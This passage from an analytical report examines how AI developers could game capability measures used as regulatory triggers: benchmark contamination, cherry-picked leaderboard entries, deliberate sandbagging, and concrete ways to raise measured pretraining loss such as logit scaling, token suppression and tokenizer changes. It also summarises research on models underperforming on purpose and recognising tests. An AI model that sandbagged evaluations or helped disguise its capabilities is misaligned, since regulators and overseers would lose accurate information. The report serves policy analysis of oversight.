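| 80% | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| 95% | 0.095 | 0.26 |

Losing points on the half-solved benchmark lowers C the most. A loss of 5 percentage points there lowers C by about 0.07 units, which is about six and a half weeks of frontier progress at 0.55 units a year. The same loss on the benchmark with a score of 95% lowers C by about nine days of progress. The curve is nearly flat at that score, so a wide range of capabilities would produce much the same result, and that benchmark has little effect on the fit.

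The same is true of single questions in Esposito and Zhang's model of benchmark quality. A question best distinguishes the top models when its difficulty is close to their capability, and questions far above or below that level are nearly useless. Developers therefore gain the most from gaming the most informative tests. These tests are also scarce, because frontier questions need expert writers and become more expensive to write as models improve.

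Under Epoch's current Bayesian method, the assumed noise shrinks as the curve flattens, so the two effects cancel. For benchmarks with the same slope and noise, a lost point counts about the same at 50%, 80% and 95%. In the example, all three values would be roughly 1. A developer would look for steep benchmarks with little noise, since halving a benchmark's noise roughly quadruples its influence.

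Adding benchmarks dilutes the effect of each one under either method. If a model has n half-solved benchmarks with slopes of 2, each has an effect of 2/n, which is 0.5 for four benchmarks and 0.1 for 20. A developer that could influence only one of the 20 would struggle to move the index. But if weak elicitation lowered every test score by 5 points, C would fall by 0.1 units, or more than nine weeks of progress, whether the index had four benchmarks or 20.

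### Splitting one benchmark in two

Ho and colleagues use only each benchmark's average score, which they warn makes the index sensitive to how people group questions into benchmarks. If someone arbitrarily splits a benchmark into two of similar difficulty, the fit effectively gives it double the weight, even though the questions and answers are the same.

In the least-squares example, suppose someone splits the half-solved benchmark into two halves, each with a slope of 2 and a score of 50%. The effect of a small fall across all of its questions rises from 1.38 to 1.64, while the effects of the other two benchmarks drop from 0.89 to 0.52 and from 0.26 to 0.16. The split benchmark's influence relative to each of the others exactly doubles.

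This can happen without anyone intending it. Epoch's current list includes both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, and both OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0. These are sequels rather than arbitrary splits, but somebody still has to judge whether a sequel measures anything new. Epoch made such a judgement for FrontierMath, where it ignores a model's score on the old version if the model has a score on the new one.

A developer that wanted a lower index could encourage several similar benchmarks in its weakest field, each reasonable on its own. Ho and colleagues suggest fitting the index to individual questions, so that it wouldn't matter which benchmark a question belonged to. However, results for individual questions aren't available for many benchmarks.

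### Effort moves to what is measured

Economists studied a similar problem in the pay of employees. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider a worker with several tasks, some of which are easier to measure than others. The worker chooses a set of efforts t, at a personal cost C(t), which produces a benefit B(t) for the employer. The employer sees only noisy signals of that effort and pays a fixed sum plus a bonus of aᵢ for each unit of signal i. If μᵢ(t) is the expected value of signal i, the worker chooses t to maximise

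a₁μ₁(t) + a₂μ₂(t) + … − C(t)

Because B(t) doesn't appear in this expression, the worker responds to the employer's interests only so far as the signals reflect them. A bonus makes the worker try harder, but it also shifts attention from one task to another. If the burden on the worker depends only on total effort, a larger bonus for one task draws effort away from the rest.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills in the tests. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the critics could be right, and that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when some tasks can be measured well. The case for rewarding a measurable task weakens as the competing tasks become harder to measure. They also mention a South Carolina teacher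 who in 1989 gave students the answers to a state test to get a better performance rating.

For an AI developer under a trigger, the task that is hard to measure is finding out what the model can do. A trigger is worse than the incentive in the teachers' case, because it penalises success at that task as well as rewarding others. The equivalent of a fixed wage would be a duty to test and publish, with no automatic consequences for a high score. California's law is fairly close to this. Such a rule gives a developer little reason to game the index, but a warning doesn't lead to anything. The rule works only if developers would do a reasonable amount of testing without a reward, just as a fixed wage works only if employees do some work without a bonus. Fear of lawsuits or curiosity might motivate some companies to do so.

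Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that employers should put easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure tasks in separate jobs, so that a strong bonus for the easily measured work can't draw effort away from the rest. That supports giving the search for dangerous abilities to people whose pay and career prospects don't depend on the model's release.

Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, examines contracts that reward something other than the employer's real objective, and applies the results to gaming. Such contracts generally give imperfect incentives, even if the worker doesn't mind risk. In Baker's model, how good the incentives are depends on whether the actions that improve the measure also serve the objective. Even a measure that has tracked the objective closely for years can fail this test once somebody has a reason to move it. The correlations between benchmarks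 in Epoch's data come from a period when developers mostly wanted high scores, so they are a poor guide to what happens when a developer stops a biology test early. Doing that lowers the score but leaves the model just as useful to somebody building a weapon.

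## Have AI developers gamed benchmark scores, and in which direction?

At least one large developer has gamed a score upward in public view, and many published coding scores are inflated because the models had seen the answers in training. None of the studies and reports cited here documents a developer lowering a score to avoid triggering regulation. That is only mildly reassuring, because until recently hardly any regulatory trigger depended on a score.

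### Testing many versions and publishing one

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which users type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited the leaderboard in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, using data on 2 million comparisons and 243 models from 42 providers. They found that a few companies were testing many private versions of a model and publishing the score of only one. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the leaderboard for images. Google had 10, and academic laboratories had none.

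Picking the best of several scores raises the result even if the model versions are identical, because each score is based on a limited number of votes and so depends partly on luck. Singh and colleagues entered the same small model twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, with margins of error of about 20 points, and four other models ranked between the two entries. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

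If luck is normally distributed, the best of 10 identical versions should score about 1.5 standard deviations above their average, and the best of 27 about 2. If the margins above are 95% intervals, a standard deviation is roughly 10 points, so the best of 27 identical versions would initially score about 20 points above their average. Singh and colleagues got larger gains in a simulation but report them inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 from 20 versions in another.

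LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It argued that the size of the simulated gain depends on a spread of scores that the researchers chose arbitrarily. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes come in. It also said that any company could test as many versions as the system had room for, and that large companies simply have more models. If a company had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, LMArena planned to mark the resulting score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived.

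LMArena is right that luck matters less as votes accumulate. It also claims that any substantial gain must come from a better model, but that is true only if "better" means "more popular with voters". If a company chooses among versions that really differ, it will pick the one voters like most and keep that advantage however many votes come in. The software developer Simon Willison complained that LMArena didn't address this kind of cherry-picking in its first reply. Many of the study's authors work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, but LMArena doesn't dispute their count of Meta's private versions in its reply.

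A company could also use private testing to lower a score, by submitting the lowest-scoring of 27 versions instead of the highest-scoring. Even if the versions were identical, random variation in their scores would make the submitted score about 20 points too low, until somebody retested the model.

### The Llama 4 entry

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, and a version of its Maverick model tuned for conversation took second place on Chatbot Arena. The version that people could download came 32nd when LMArena tested it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests, in which the tuned version gave long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. A statistical correction for style moved it from second place to fifth.

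Whether Meta broke a rule is less clear. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the leaderboard didn't specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the entry's name. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised. Meta's head of generative AI denied a separate accusation that the company had trained on test questions. Yann LeCun later told the Financial Times, as he was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks (The Decoder, *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*).

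This is gaming in the sense used here, because the score went up and the product stayed the same. A composite index gives some protection if its operator tests the released model. On the ECI, the released Maverick ranked 15th of the 101 models tracked at the time, according to Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*. The index would have given less protection if it had relied on Meta's own figures and Meta had chosen the best version for each component.

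### Memorised test questions

A more common problem is contamination, where a model's training data includes test questions or their answers. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because developers train on enormous amounts of public text and code, and most benchmarks are public.

Researchers can look for signs that a model was trained on a benchmark's questions by writing new questions of the same kind and comparing the scores. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) did this for GSM8k, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. Some models lost up to 8% in accuracy on the new questions, and models that were more likely to generate the text of the old questions tended to lose more. The leading models of the time lost little or nothing.

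Leading models have done worse on coding tests. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real bug reports from 12 open-source projects. For each one, the model has to change the code so that it passes tests the model can't see. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the company developed the set as part of its safety framework, in which the ability to complete software tasks was a key component of the "Medium" risk level for autonomy. The benchmark also became a standard figure in launch announcements, and the known distortions in developers' favour all raised the score.

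OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had memorised parts of the benchmark. Given only a task's ID, Gemini reproduced details of the bug report and the official fix. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve without prior knowledge. In one, the tests required a parameter that the bug report never mentioned, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had memorised the parameter from a later version of the software.

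The audit also found errors that lower scores. Engineers examined 138 problems that an earlier OpenAI model often failed and judged 59.4% of them seriously flawed, mostly because the tests rejected correct solutions. Those roughly 82 problems make up 16% of the whole set, so a perfect programmer with no memory of the answers might score only about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%. If a regulator had set a trigger at 90%, a model would have needed to remember some answers to reach it.

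OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation less than five months later. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some tests were too strict, while others let incomplete fixes pass. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the withdrawal to 8 July 2026.

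Artificial Analysis removed SWE-Bench Pro from its composite index of coding agents in June because some models had copied the solution from the project's record of past changes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that, with the replacement test, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 and overtook Claude Code running Opus 4.8, which had 73. If a score of 70 on the index had triggered regulation, changing that one component would have put Codex over the threshold.

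In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of a coding score comes from memory by disguising the projects. They reworded the bug reports, renamed files and functions, changed the order of the code and rewrote parts of it without changing what it did. A class called QuerySet might become LedgerSuite. Scores on SWE-bench Verified fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, and renaming lowered them the most. On tasks created after the models' release, the same disguise didn't lower the success rate, which suggests that it doesn't make the problems themselves much harder, though the models did need more steps to find their way around. Three of the four models tested were small, cheap ones, so the figures may not carry over to the best models.

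*BenchChecker* (2026) takes a simpler approach and removes the problems that look contaminated. The ten leading entries on SWE-bench Verified then lost up to 11.8% of their scores. Their losses exceeded 20% on tasks that would take a person one to four hours, but stayed below 10% on shorter ones. On Multi-SWE-bench, a related benchmark whose leading entries used older models, the loss reached 55.9%. Memorization therefore seems to help most on the hardest tasks, which a regulator would rely on to tell the strongest models apart.

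Apparent recall is not always evidence of contamination, because details such as file names are often easy to guess. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an earlier finding that models could name the right file up to 76% of the time in SWE-bench tasks and up to 53% of the time in projects outside the benchmark.

Some developers now correct for contamination themselves. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.7, it screened three versions of SWE-bench for signs of memorisation and excluded the flagged problems from its main scores, according to *SWE Atlas* (2026). This is good practice while customers reward high scores. If high scores triggered regulation, however, it would give a developer a respectable way to lower its score, because the developer decides which successes to discard as memorised.

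### Why contamination matters more for a trigger than for a ranking

Xiao and Cheng (2026) provide the strongest evidence that contamination does limited harm, in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*. They compared 47 public models' scores on original questions from four benchmarks with their scores on reworded versions, because a model that has memorised a question should do better on the original wording. To check the method, they applied it to models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. The average gain was almost 19 percentage points where the test set had leaked, and there was no gain for models trained only on legitimate practice material.

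The public models' rankings on the original and reworded questions had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved by more than three places. The models were fairly old, from the period of Llama 2 and Llama 3, but the result is convincing for anyone who uses a leaderboard to choose between such models.

Unlike a ranking, a trigger compares each score with a fixed value. If contamination adds 5 points to every model's score, the ranking stays the same but every model reaches the trigger early, so comparing rankings can't detect the problem. An early alarm may be safer than a late one, but developers could then fairly argue for a higher trigger, and nobody would know exactly how much higher it should be.

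Held-out questions reduce the problem but don't remove it. *GIM* (2026) compares 47 model configurations' scores on public and private questions from one new benchmark. It finds a correlation of about 0.97 and no sign that any model did unusually well on the public questions. This is a weak test because the public questions had had little time to leak. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, distinguish five kinds of contamination and conclude that a private test set prevents only the direct kind. Another kind arises during the evaluation itself. Copying a fix from a project's history is presumably an example, and a model can do that on a question it has never seen.

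### The test by the ECI's authors

Ho and colleagues looked for gaming across many benchmarks and found no statistically significant sign of it. They counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if at least one of eight large developers had ever publicly reported a score on it. They estimated each model's capability separately from 9 such benchmarks and from 10 others, all created in 2024 or later so that the two groups would be similarly difficult. If developers had been gaming the benchmarks they report, their models should have looked more capable on the first group.

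The two estimates need a common scale, so one benchmark has to appear in both groups as an anchor. Ho and colleagues repeated the comparison with different anchors and averaged the results. Capability came out 0.12 units higher on the optimized-for group. At the frontier trend of 0.55 units a year, this is about eleven weeks of progress, although they describe it as a sixth of a year. They also split the benchmarks at random, 100 times for each anchor, to see how often chance alone would produce a gap that large. It did so 10% to 37% of the time, depending on the anchor, with an average of 22%. These figures are all above the 5% threshold that researchers usually use for calling a result significant.

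This is useful evidence against the view that benchmark progress is mostly an illusion. A gap of 0.12 units is small compared with the total progress of recent years. The gap would still matter for a model close to a trigger, since it corresponds to roughly 3 points on the public ECI scale, about the same as the margin of error for Claude Fable 5.

The test also has blind spots, and the most important follows from the formula behind the index. Suppose that every model gains δ units on a benchmark by practising for it. The predicted score is then

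σ(α(C + δ − D)) = σ(α(C − (D − δ)))

The right-hand side describes models that haven't improved, taking a benchmark that is δ units easier. The fit can't distinguish this from the situation on the left-hand side, so it attributes the shared gain to an easier benchmark and leaves the estimated capabilities unchanged. Gaming that all developers do to the same extent would therefore not show up in those estimates.

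Gaming by a single developer could also be hard to detect. Both fits must reproduce roughly the same average score on the anchor, so the average capability of the models tested on it comes out about the same in each. If one company inflates its scores, its models look better on the optimized-for group and its competitors' models look worse, so much of the difference cancels out in the average. Comparing the gaps company by company would be a more sensitive test.

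The grouping is also rough, because a single published score doesn't show that a developer practised for a benchmark, and developers can practise for benchmarks they never report. Both kinds of error would make the two groups more alike and shrink the gap between them. With only 19 benchmarks, the effect of moderate gaming could easily fail to reach statistical significance. The result is also not evidence for or against downward gaming, which developers had little reason to attempt at the time.

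### Models that underperform on purpose

Research on deliberately low scores has focused on what models can do. In 2024, van der Weij and colleagues showed that leading models could do badly on tests of dangerous abilities while keeping their general performance. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) summarises their conclusion: scores can be shaped by "the model or its handlers". Those handlers could include a developer that wanted to stay under a trigger. But researchers asked for the low scores in these experiments, so the results show that the method works but not whether any company has used it.

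More capable models seem to be better at deliberately scoring low. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an experiment in which models first took a general knowledge test and were then told what accuracy to aim for. Models that were stronger at reasoning and following instructions could hide more of their ability, and several closed commercial models hid a marked amount. The models closest to a capability trigger would probably also be the most able to score just below it.

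*In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) finds that hints about the consequences of an evaluation can be enough to make a model underperform, even without an instruction to do so or any training in deception. Programming tasks were an exception, with some models writing in their reasoning that they intended to do badly and then producing correct code anyway. The paper's explanation is that code has to run, which leaves less room for a deliberately weak answer. If so, programming scores would be harder to lower this way than scores on written questions. Commercial pressure also already protects programming scores.

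Detecting such behaviour from the answers alone is difficult. Psychologists test for faked memory loss with multiple-choice questions. Someone who really doesn't know the answers should do about as well as chance, so anyone who does much worse must know the right answers and be avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this test on small language models told to underperform, but the method failed because the models favoured certain positions in the list instead of avoiding the correct answers. In follow-up work on option order, 58% of Llama-3-8B's answers were E or F. An examiner could look for that pattern, but a more capable model that can hit a chosen accuracy might not show it.

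Models may also recognise a test and behave better than they would in ordinary use. In *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI*, Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues (2026) tested 11 open-weight reasoning models in more than 1,000 scenarios covering seven kinds of misconduct, including deception and the gaming of evaluations. They detected risky behaviour in 14% to 73% of cases, depending on the model. Newer generations showed far less of it than older ones, and Kumarage and colleagues suspect this is partly because newer models recognise that they are being tested. The newer models may also be safer, and the detection rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

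A warning index that included tests like these could fall without anyone at the company deciding to lower it. The company would still benefit, and would have less reason to investigate a suspiciously good result than a bad one. A regulator that wanted to blame the developer would have to show that the developer knew about the behaviour or had trained the model in a way that encouraged it.

### Why a developer's low score would be hard to spot

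Most of the methods that exposed inflated scores wouldn't detect lowered ones. Memorisation leaves traces in the model, such as a quoted bug fix, but a tester who stops trying early leaves none. Comparing scores on public and private questions doesn't help either, because weak prompts lower both.

Low scores also have many innocent causes. When Artificial Analysis first tested Llama 4, its software didn't accept answers in the form "The best answer is A". The Decoder reports that accepting them raised the smaller Llama 4 model, Scout, from 36 to 43 on the firm's composite index, and the larger one, Maverick, by one point. The error was unintentional, and Meta had good reason to want it fixed. If a score of 40 had triggered regulation, a developer in Meta's position might have noticed the same error and not reported it.

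Outsiders caught the Llama 4 entry because they could download the model and found it disappointing. Customers are less likely to complain that a model is better than its published score, and few outsiders can repeat tests involving biological weapons. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) notes that developers report most frontier scores themselves, and that independent checks, even on ordinary benchmarks, come weeks to months after release. A rule meant to delay a dangerous release would have failed by then.

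An outside team might eventually get a much higher score from the same model with modest effort. This would show the original score was wrong, but proving intent would probably require internal messages or a witness. Even for Llama 4, where anyone could compare the two versions, the claim that the team had fudged the results came from a departing executive.

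## Could developers get around a limit set on pretraining loss?

Developers could probably get around such a limit, often without breaking any rule. Loss has an advantage over the tests described so far because testers don't have to elicit good answers from the model, so their effort should make little difference to the result. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed common limits based partly on loss. Kaplan's reply for Anthropic, less than two weeks later, gave figures for models that had become far more capable while their loss hardly changed.

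### What OpenAI proposed

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measurement with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The evaluator gives the model the first three words, looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and does the same for each token in the test text. With probabilities p₁ to p_N for the correct tokens, the loss is

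L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Perplexity is e^L, where L is the loss, and OpenAI calls L log-perplexity. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69. Better models have lower losses, so a limit on loss is a floor, and a developer that wanted to avoid it would try to make the loss look higher. This is still downward gaming, because it makes the model look weaker.

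Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) gives the losses of OpenAI's models back to GPT-3.5. They include about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.7, and wants developers to agree on common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. OpenAI staff said soon afterwards that this was not yet a specific proposal.

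The case for loss rests on Pachocki's argument that training a predictor on a very large body of text produces the intelligence, and that most other techniques only harness it. If so, surprising new abilities will mainly follow improvements in prediction. A benchmark can only detect an ability that somebody thought to test for, and Pachocki admits to not knowing what will appear at a loss of 0.68, or whether anyone is testing for it today. The proposal also assumes that models will get better at recognising evaluations. This should distort loss less than benchmark scores, because the evaluator reads the model's probabilities instead of asking it to perform a task.

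Loss also reflects better training methods, which a compute threshold misses. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who made this point in favour of the proposal. If a company learned to train an equally good base model with a tenth of the computation, the model would fall below a compute threshold but have the same loss.

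### Capability gains that loss misses

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it for a limit. The most serious is that it doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. Four OpenAI models illustrate the problem. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), oaoage's Japanese report on the reply, lists their losses beside their scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. The last column adds Epoch AI's public scores.

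| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | Public ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on the AECI. The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 equals more than a year and a half of progress at the frontier's recent pace. The public scores are all within two points of Anthropic's, so the argument doesn't depend on Anthropic's calculations. Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but AECI scores of 130, 133 and 140.

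Kaplan, quoted in Faisal (2026), *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. A low loss is therefore good evidence that a model is capable, but a regulator also needs to know that the models it leaves alone are weak, and a high loss doesn't establish that.

The gap can last for years. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Over the same period, the public ECI of OpenAI's models rose from 126 to 153. A limit slightly below GPT-4's loss would probably have allowed most of that progress.

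A limit could also widen the gap. If companies can't improve pretraining, they have a reason to do more reinforcement learning, just as Holmstrom and Milgrom's workers favor the tasks that earn a bonus. They might pretrain smaller models and then train them harder. Kaplan considers this the more dangerous path, because reinforcement learning carries a greater risk of teaching a model to pursue something its developers didn't intend. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also cites Anthropic's reply as saying that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Capability might then jump once the limit was lifted.

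Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to estimate how much progress would continue under a cap. The data cover 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. The method fits

ECI = a + b × (loss of the base model) + c × (release date)

so c is the yearly gain for models with the same loss. It came out at 6.9 ECI points a year, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about 52% of the pace remained when loss stayed fixed. On this estimate, a cap would at best cut the speed of progress roughly in half. Ivanov notes that this could still be worth doing.

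The real figure could be higher or lower. No company in the sample was under a cap, and one that was would presumably put more into reinforcement learning. But some open models may have improved by learning from the outputs of stronger closed models, which a general cap would also slow down. With only nineteen models, it is also hard to separate the effect of release date from the effect of loss, because newer models tend to have lower loss.

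### Making the loss worse on purpose

All of this would happen even with honest measurements. Kaplan's remaining objection is that a developer could game the limit by changing the training set-or evaluation format so that the loss gets worse but the model doesn't. According to 凤凰网's report of the argument, getting around a limit this way would cost almost nothing.

Ivanov gives an extreme example. A model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it assigns a probability of zero to some correct tokens, but it could be arbitrarily capable otherwise. A subtler version is easy to work out. If a developer divides the probability of the correct token by k in a fraction f of cases, the loss rises by

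ΔL = f × ln k

For one token in a hundred and k = 1,000, the measured loss rises by 0.01 × 6.9 = 0.069. A model with a true loss of 0.69, inside the range where Pachocki expects new capabilities, would then have a measured loss of about 0.76. The developer could pick tokens that hardly matter to users, such as those in a common layout for code comments, and correct the model's predictions of them in later training.

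A developer could also make the model less confident about everything. Halving the internal scores from which a model computes its probabilities would turn a 90–10 choice between two tokens into 75–25. The loss gets worse on any text, so keeping the test text secret wouldn't prevent this. But the model still ranks the tokens in the same order, and the developer can undo the change before selling it. An auditor with access to the model could also undo it, by trying different scalings and recording the lowest loss.

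Less blatant methods would be harder to challenge. A company could leave most code out of pretraining and add it in a later stage, which would raise the loss on a test made of code. It could also declare pretraining finished earlier. Companies already divide training in different ways for good reasons, so the rule would need to define where pretraining ends.

Customers offer some protection against the gaming of programming scores, but not of pretraining loss, because they buy the finished model and never see the base model's loss. Memorisation, however, helps the regulator. A model that has seen the test text predicts it better, which brings it closer to the limit, so the developer has a reason to keep that text out of its training data.

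People who want AI development to slow down disagree about how serious the gaming problem is. In a comment on *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Manheim, 2026), Zach Stein-Perlman called perplexity "very Goodhartable". Stein-Perlman thinks it is surely easy to raise perplexity while only trivially harming the abilities that matter. David Manheim, who co-wrote the classification of Goodhart effects described earlier, replied that the perplexity of a pretrained model is harder to game than most plausible alternatives, but agreed that a developer could game it fairly trivially by deliberately sabotaging the model on a given dataset.

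Pretraining loss should resist the kind of drift that weak elicitation produces in benchmark scores, because commercial pressure pushes developers to lower it and they can't try several prompts and publish the worst result. However, a binding limit would reward developers for deliberately raising the loss. This sabotage would leave more evidence than ending a test early, since someone has to plan the change and build it into the model. No developer is known to have done this, but none has been under such a limit.

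Both critics also think a limit on pretraining alone is not enough. Stein-Perlman would rather limit compute or delay deployment, and doubts that anyone could produce strong evidence that it was safe to resume. Manheim would first stop all training until rules are agreed.

### Comparing one company's loss with another's

Loss per token is a poor unit for a common limit because developers use different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, and these cut the same text differently. Manheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Smaller tokens are easier to predict, so Anthropic's loss per token is lower and its models appear closer to any fixed limit than they are.

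Suppose two models predict a 4,000-byte passage equally well. (A byte holds one letter of ordinary English text.) The negative logarithms add up to 700 for each model. If one tokenizer makes 1,000 tokens of the passage and the other 1,300, the losses per token are 0.70 and 0.54. The usual correction is to divide by the length of the text:

loss per byte = loss per token × (number of tokens / number of bytes)

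With this correction, both models score 0.175. Without it, a developer could avoid a limit by adopting a tokenizer that splits text into larger pieces. If the tokenizer split the same passage into 900 tokens, the model's loss per token would be 0.78.

OpenAI staff responded to the criticism by saying that adjusting for tokenizers wasn't hard, and Ivanov did adjust for them. But the correction only works if everyone measures the same text in the same way. OpenAI used text from its own codebase. Kaplan's curve for Anthropic comes from different data and different code, so readers can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their heights. A shared test would need text that no developer had trained on, and an outsider would have to be able to test every base model on it, including unreleased ones. It would also need fixed rules on things such as how much preceding text the model sees, because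 more context usually makes prediction easier.

The same problem can arise within a company. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the published chart doesn't correct for the change. If the new tokenizer split the test text into 5% fewer tokens, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be about 0.86 on the old scale. That is a much larger improvement over GPT-4's 0.91 than the chart shows, so the new tokenizer could explain some of the apparent standstill in pretraining after 2023. Comparing GPT-4o with o1 and o3 should still be valid if they share a tokenizer.

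### Why did OpenAI's loss start falling faster?

METR's analysis of the OpenAI data covers 13 models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the ratio ranges from about four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend. The change in rate matters for a limit because going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

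The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. The test text is code, and developers have trained recent models with more emphasis on code, so those models might have improved more on this test than in general. OpenAI also acknowledges that the test uses little text. Don't Worry About the Vase expresses doubt that an artefact explains the break. Ivanov measured the open models on code, web pages and miscellaneous text and got nearly the same result each time, which gives that view some indirect support. The result suggests that code is a reasonable test in general, but it doesn't rule out a problem with OpenAI's particular sample.

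Even if the break in the trend is real, the faster progress may not continue. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the accumulated improvements together in a model from around March 2026. If so, the steep part of the curve reflects delayed progress, and extending it into 2027 would overestimate later gains. gw isn't certain of this explanation but thinks it should be the default until someone offers a better one, and criticises METR for leaving it out.

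Neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index has a matching break in early 2026, as Techkoll reports from a METR research note of 5 December. As a possible explanation, the note suggests that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, such as extended reasoning, and that progress in this skill can raise benchmark scores with little change in loss. OpenAI's earlier gains may have come mostly from better reasoning and its recent ones more from pretraining, which would have kept its overall progress fairly steady. METR also finds that Anthropic's loss seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's.

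### The other measures, and who benefits from them

Kaplan doesn't reject shared limits. Besides loss, Kaplan would track the finished model's general capability (using a number such as the ECI), whether the model can evade the systems that monitor it, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors working inside the companies would check the figures for models that outsiders can't use. The measures could support a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that companies wait a set number of days after training a model before using it to develop stronger AI. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic had already published figures on compute allocation, oversight of AI agents, and AI's share of its research.

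Since OpenAI's proposal also allows for "other measurements", the two companies could plausibly agree. If a limit took effect when any one measure reached its threshold, it could apply to GPT-4.5 because of its loss and to o3 because of its capability score. But adding other measures brings back the problems that loss avoids. A model can underperform on a test of evading monitors, testers can give up early, and a company's estimate of how much AI speeds up its research will depend heavily on its own judgement.

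Each company also has a commercial interest in the choice. A limit on loss alone would leave OpenAI free to use the kind of training that gave it most of its gains from 2023 to 2025. Without a tokenizer correction, the limit would also apply to Anthropic too early. Manheim objects that someone negotiating a common rule in good faith wouldn't leave the other side to explain why the rule needs adjusting. Anthropic would have more influence over a capability index if it reported its own version.

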